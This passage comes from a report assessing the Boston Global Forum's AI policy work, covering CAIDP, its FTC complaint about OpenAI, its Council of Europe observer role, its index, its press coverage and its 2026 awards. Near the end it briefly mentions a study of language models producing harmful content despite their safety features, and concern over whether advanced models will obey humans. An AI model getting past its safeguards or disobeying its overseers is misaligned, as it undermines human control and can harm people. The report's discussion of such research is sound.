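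CAIDP also became the larger organisation. Granted AI's *Caidp*, a summary of tax data, puts its annual revenue at about $924,000 but doesn't state the year. That is roughly four times the institute's revenue in 2024. CAIDP's donors include the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Omidyar Network. It lists fourteen staff, though some are teaching fellows and one is a consultant, while the institute reported no employees.

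### The complaint about OpenAI

In March 2023 CAIDP filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices and called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". According to InfluenceWatch, CAIDP wanted the agency to set up an independent board to monitor the product. The same month, Rotenberg signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

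An FTC investigation of OpenAI became public that July. The complaint may have contributed to it, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. ChatGPT was already among the most talked-about products in the world, and the agency could have acted on news reports, other complaints or its own initiative. InfluenceWatch's source for the investigation is CAIDP's own case page. CAIDP filed the complaint more than a year after becoming independent, and nothing connects the forum with it.

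### A seat at the treaty talks

The forum has a better claim to some credit for CAIDP's work at the Council of Europe. On 26 February 2021 the Council made CAIDP an observer at the committee that was examining whether to draft a treaty on AI. Observers can follow the discussions and comment but cannot vote. CAIDP was then still a project of the institute, so for some months the institute had a place, through Rotenberg's team, in the process that led to the first binding international convention on AI, a closer involvement than the forum gained through any of its own declarations.

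CAIDP kept its observer status when a new committee took over. The new committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, spoke at the clinic's graduation in April 2022. Rotenberg, an insider, says that CAIDP contributed to drafting the treaty and campaigned for it, and that non-governmental organisations succeeded in keeping private companies within its scope.

### Who uses the index

Much of the praise for the index comes from people connected with it. Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, called it "an essential tool" in an endorsement on the web page for the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), and she now sits on CAIDP's board. Another endorser, Wonki Min, is a former board member. The World Privacy Forum praised the index in *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index*, and its founder, Pam Dixon, had helped research the first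 edition. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, called the index "a trusted global reference", but his organisation had worked with CAIDP for years, and the quotation comes from Rotenberg's slides.

The Utah legislature's papers for its interim committees include the executive summary of the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022*, which was published in 2023. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists the index in an online research collection as *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index* (2022). In *The bible of AI and democracy is here*, Spanz (2025) recommended the fifth edition to readers of a European website on AI.

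These are modest signs. A summary in a committee's papers means someone thought legislators should see it, and a catalogue entry means a librarian or editor thought it worth finding. Neither shows that a government changed a policy to improve its score, which is the purpose of such an index. But people outside the forum's circle did pick up a document and pass it on for its content, and evidence of that is hard to find for the Social Contract or the proposed accord.

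### How much credit belongs to the forum

At Tuan's invitation, the institute gave Rotenberg a base within months of his leaving EPIC. It published the first index, let the centre collect tax-deductible donations before it had its own charitable status, and was still housing the centre when the clinic began and the Council of Europe admitted the centre as an observer. Inviting Rotenberg was a good decision for an organisation of the institute's size, and without it the first index would probably have come out later.

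The index would probably have come out without the institute. Rotenberg had already published a sourcebook on AI policy in 2019 and 2020, and he brought the survey method and many of the people with him. The outside reviewers of the first index included David Banisar and Graham Greenleaf, who had worked on the early privacy survey, and Katitza Rodriguez, who had co-edited it. The foundation money and most of the contributors came after the centre left the institute.

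The project has lasted longer at CAIDP than the forum's ideas have. Dukakis wrote in his foreword to the first index that it would "measure our success" towards shared goals, meaning governments' commitment to the Social Contract and the Democratic Alliance. CAIDP still ranks countries, but its published goals do not include the Social Contract or the Alliance. They are to promote the Universal Guidelines, to monitor how governments apply the OECD and UNESCO texts, and to support the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention.

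## How the press, scholars and AI safety researchers have treated it

Most of the published coverage of the forum's AI work was either written by insiders or quotes only insiders. There is little independent coverage, and the most substantial piece dates from 2018.

### The press

On 10 August 2018 the Associated Press published an interview with Dukakis about AIWS (*Dukakis*, 2018). Web searches found no other original news report on the programme. Local newspapers in Oklahoma and Massachusetts carried the story, and the Daily Hampshire Gazette ran it in full.

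AIWS wanted the UN to set up a body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to seek agreements among governments to use AI only for constructive purposes. Dukakis told AP that such agreements would help prevent election hacking. He thought AI could make government more efficient but would never replace human judgement, and he laughed at the idea of teaching ethics to a machine. Patterson described a more practical obstacle, which was that government agencies store data in different forms and some of their software is very old.

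AP had no tie to the forum, so the story counts as independent. But the reporter quoted only forum members and included no outside comment on its proposals. Much of the story is about Dukakis himself, including his reputation as a "technocrat" and his defeat in 1988. A former presidential candidate taking up AI at 84 is newsworthy regardless of the proposals' merit, so the interview is better evidence of Dukakis's fame than of interest in AIWS.

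Three days later, Flood (2018) rewrote the interview as *Former US Presidential candidate* for a government technology website and called AIWS a "special pressure group". A web search therefore returns several articles from that August, but all are based on the same AP interview.

The Boston press has mostly given the forum space for its own opinions. A search for Boston Globe reporting on its AI work found only a letter to the editor, *Congress should follow EU's lead on regulating AI* (Dukakis and Nguyen, 2023). In it, Dukakis and Nguyen (Tuan's family name) asked Congress to create an independent regulator modelled on the one then proposed for the EU. They also praised the Globe for expanding its coverage of AI. A search for coverage in The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, found nothing.

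*Dukakis, Tuan, Pentland Say AI 'Bill Of Rights' Must Be Global* (Dukakis, Nguyen and Pentland, 2023) ran as an opinion piece in the Boston Business Journal in December 2022, and MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reposted it. The piece welcomed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding recommendations released that October, and presented the forum's digital alliance and the four principles of Choucri's accord as a basis for international rules. A reader who finds it on MIT's website might take it for an MIT view, but Dukakis, Nguyen and Pentland wrote "as leaders of the Boston Global Forum".

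Weldon's August 2025 article for risk managers is the fullest recent profile, but it has the same limitation as the AP story. Weldon quotes only Tuan, Nakayama and Dukakis. Nakayama calls AIWS "indispensable to shaping the future of society", and Tuan predicts that the forum's AI-Finance Platform will improve fraud detection and risk assessment. Weldon doesn't mention any bank that had tried the platform. Later that year, CTO Magazine published a long question-and-answer interview with Tuan, according to the Boston Global Forum. A search for recent news in early December 2026 found nothing about the forum.

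### Scholarly citations

Academic citations could be a better test, since a scholar who cites a text has at least found some use for it. The searches for this topic covered the open web but not citation databases such as Google Scholar, so they didn't produce a citation count for the Social Contract or for the forum's paper on AI in government. One citation they did find shows why a raw count would be misleading.

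*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) examines how far countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania take part in making the rules for AI. Its passage on the Universal Guidelines for AI cites a 2018 page from the forum's website. The Public Voice coalition sponsored these twelve principles, and technology policy experts and civil society groups endorsed them at a 2018 conference of privacy commissioners. The forum didn't write them. Rotenberg helped draft them, but he didn't join the forum's sister institute until two years later.

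Okolo and Raji cite the forum's page as a source for something other people had done, and they cite Rotenberg's policy centre for the same fact. Elsewhere in the chapter they discuss the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation, the Council of Europe's convention and many national plans, but they don't mention the forum again. A database would record one citation of the forum, although Okolo and Raji used none of its ideas.

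Searching by title creates a different problem, because "social contract" is a popular phrase. In one research archive, the top result for the forum's Social Contract was a different paper, *The Social Contract for AI* (Snyder Caron and Gupta, 2020), published three months before the forum's text. The paper argues that such a contract arises when society broadly agrees to adopt AI, and that this requires an accepted purpose, a safe method, a level of risk that takes society into account and a beneficial outcome.

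The same month, a research agenda titled *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) included a project called "social contract learning". The project would study how AI systems could learn to respect the terms of a social contract with states, businesses and humanity as a whole, and ARCHES suggested self-driving cars as an early case. The idea came from Rousseau and later philosophers. Both works predate the forum's Social Contract, so neither could have borrowed from it, but a careless search could count either as a sign of its influence.

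The forum's text is easy to find. MIT's repository holds it as a working paper dated 2022, and a Malaysian university library catalogues that copy, listing the ten signatories of AI World Society's text as its authors. Two of the ten, Choucri and Pentland, were MIT professors. The repository copy makes the text easier to cite, but it isn't evidence that anyone has cited it.

"Concepts of AIWS and AI-Government" has a more conventional academic origin. According to Boston Global Forum's *AIWS and the Age of Global Enlightenment*, Dukakis, Tuan, Choucri, Patterson, Silbersweig and the computer scientist John Savage wrote it for a symposium on intelligent systems in St Petersburg in October 2018. All six had ties to the forum. Citation counts for either text should exclude self-citations, because Choucri and Pentland are working academics who could easily cite their own work, as contributors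 to the forum's 2016 G7 submission did.

Inventories of AI ethics guidelines are another place to look for the forum's work. The best known is probably *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which lists guidelines from companies, universities and international bodies with their dates and intended audiences. It is unconfirmed whether the inventory includes the forum's 2018 model. Because the compilers found documents through web searches and by following citations between documents, an entry would show only that the model was visible in 2018 or 2019, not that anyone had adopted it.

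The forum also claims to have introduced the term "AI Assistant". In a 2026 post, the Michael Dukakis Institute traced both the name and the idea behind it to the forum's Social Contract, which it dated to 2019. This can't be right as stated, because AI World Society dated the Social Contract 9 September 2020, and Apple and Amazon had been selling products with the assistants Siri and Alexa for years before that. The forum may mean the Social Contract's narrower and more distinctive idea of AI assistants as a centre of power.

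### The 2026 awards

In April 2026 the forum named fifty "America 250: AI Pioneers" to mark the 250th anniversary of American independence. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Boston Global Forum, 2026). The list also includes well-known critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford.

Tuan conceived and curated the list with colleagues. It was limited to people whose most important work was done in the United States or through American institutions and had fundamentally changed a field. The Boston Global Forum said that "distinguished professors" had nominated Tuan as one of the fifty, but that Tuan had chosen not to be on the list. It planned to launch a worldwide version of the award at the UN General Assembly that September and to hold a meeting of the winners at Davos in January 2027.

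The list shows whom the forum admires, but it doesn't show that Altman or Huang had read anything the forum published, since an organisation can honour people without their involvement. Some honorees took part in the conference on 1 May, which is better evidence of a connection.

One of them was Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist, who accepted the award on behalf of the group. Dwork spoke about differential privacy, a mathematical method for learning from a set of personal data so that the results are almost the same whether or not any one person is in it. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Professor Cynthia Dwork's Acceptance Remarks* (2026) reports that she also argued that the choice between scaling up AI responsibly or irresponsibly is a matter for governance and democracy. The institute then called differential privacy a cornerstone of "Trust Infrastructure", its name for the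 forum's latest proposal. But Dwork and her colleagues had introduced the method in 2006, eleven years before AIWS began.

Daphne Koller, who founded the drug discovery company insitro, gave a technical keynote arguing that AI models need to represent the relationships between things, such as a dog, a frisbee and children in a picture of a beach. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's summary, she doesn't mention AIWS. Dwork and Koller's willingness to speak at a forum event is a sign that the forum can attract eminent people, but neither talk depended on the forum's ideas.

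Vint Cerf has a much closer tie to the forum. He had already won its AI award and signed the Social Contract, and in May he was one of the fifty pioneers. At the conference he accepted the forum's peace and security award as a symbolic representative of the American people. The forum published his remarks as *Vint Cerf's Acceptance Speech* (2026). The subtitle is about building "Information Trust Infrastructure", which is also the name of one of the forum's projects.

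Universities often announce their professors' prizes, which gives the forum publicity on respected websites. UCLA's engineering school, UCLA Samueli, reported the forum's award in *Judea Pearl Named AI Pioneer by Boston Global Forum* (2026). Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, is an emeritus professor at UCLA, where Dukakis is a visiting professor. The school was careful to put the forum's description of the winners in quotation marks.

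John Cabot University in Rome was less careful when it headlined an earlier notice *Institute Director Francesco Lapenta Invited to Harvard AIWS Award*. The forum gives the award, and Harvard was only the venue. The headline was probably an honest slip, since the university wrote in the notice's first sentence that the forum had invited Lapenta. Still, a reader who saw only the headline would think that Harvard had honoured the winner, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill.

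### AI safety researchers

Many AI safety researchers, who try to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, post on the website LessWrong. A web search for the Boston Global Forum's name together with "LessWrong" found no mention of the organization there. The search did not cover the EA Forum, a similar site, or the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI.

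The Boston Global Forum's agenda overlaps only partly with that of AI safety researchers. One of the two main panels in May 2026 covered privacy, fairness, accountability and democratic government, and the forum also planned a "Hollywood dialogue" on storytelling and an AIWS Film Park. Its other recent projects include a bank, a charter for ethical finance and a declaration responding to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on human dignity. Many people who work on AI ethics or digital government would recognise parts of this programme, but researchers studying whether a model will deceive its operators would find less to use.

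That difference shows in the list of fifty pioneers. Only Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has "AI Safety & Alignment" as his field. Amodei appears under "Safe & Beneficial AI". The forum acknowledged leaving out Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists to warn about the dangers of AI, and explained that Bengio had done his main work in Canada.

The forum has some links to researchers in neighbouring fields. Choucri, who studies international relations, and Pentland, who works on data and society, sit on its board of directors, according to the forum's *Outcompeting China Starts Here*. Rotenberg's policy centre was the forum's strongest link to mainstream AI policy, but the centre has left.

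Cansu Canca, an AI ethicist at Northeastern University and an AIWS board member, comes closest to the daily work of safety research. Weldon mentions a study Canca co-wrote on how language models can still produce harmful content despite their safety features. Such studies help developers find weaknesses. Weldon does not say that the forum commissioned or paid for the study, and without such a connection the credit belongs to Canca rather than the forum.

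In 2026 the forum also began to comment on the most advanced models, publishing *Mythos and the Path to AIWS Trust Infrastructure* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The forum argued that such models were becoming capable of cyber operations and important to world politics, and that the right response was neither panic nor unrestricted acceleration.

That summer, the Michael Dukakis Institute published a post about an American order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. By the institute's account, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from domestic ones in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. The institute wrote that the episode had moved attention from misuse by people to what a model can do on its own, which is also a central concern of safety researchers. It responded with the principle that humans must remain in command.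 Most safety researchers would agree, but the hard part is finding out whether a given system will obey, and the post proposed no test or technical control for that.

The Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7* argued that a list of trusted partners, which determines who may use the most advanced AI, cannot define what makes an AI system trustworthy. The distinction is useful because a model can be dangerous even in the hands of an approved customer. The forum also claimed to have named trust as the "organizing principle of the AI Age" months before the G7's 2026 summit. This claim to originality is weak, since G7 ministers had discussed trust in AI at length in March 2018.

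The most debatable of these commentaries is the Michael Dukakis Institute's *From Ankara to Boston* (July 2026). It argues that power over advanced AI will inevitably be concentrated and is safest under the American constitutional system. This is in tension with Dukakis's 2018 proposal for a UN body, although a national gatekeeper could exist alongside an international agency. Others could object that one country's courts and elections give little protection to people in other countries. Web searches found no safety researcher who had defended or disputed the argument.

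### Outside assessments

Searches found no substantive assessment of the forum's AI work, favourable or critical, by anyone without a tie to it. NYU DRI's short entry describes the forum but does not judge it. Together with the results of searches for news coverage and LessWrong mentions, this suggests that the forum has low visibility among journalists and AI safety researchers.

Limited attention doesn't mean the work is poor. Reporters and researchers ignore plenty of good policy papers, and a group that focuses on digital government and conferences for political leaders might not come up on a website about AI risk. A web search can also miss paywalled newspaper archives, printed books and articles in Vietnamese or Japanese. Those articles matter because the organisation has so many contacts in Vietnam and Japan.

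Think-tank rankings are another possible source. The University of Pennsylvania's Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program published one of the best known, the *2019 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report*, when AIWS was about two years old. Whether the forum appears in it is unconfirmed. A place in the ranking would show that the forum had some standing among think tanks, but would be weak evidence about AIWS because the forum had also worked on maritime disputes and cybersecurity.
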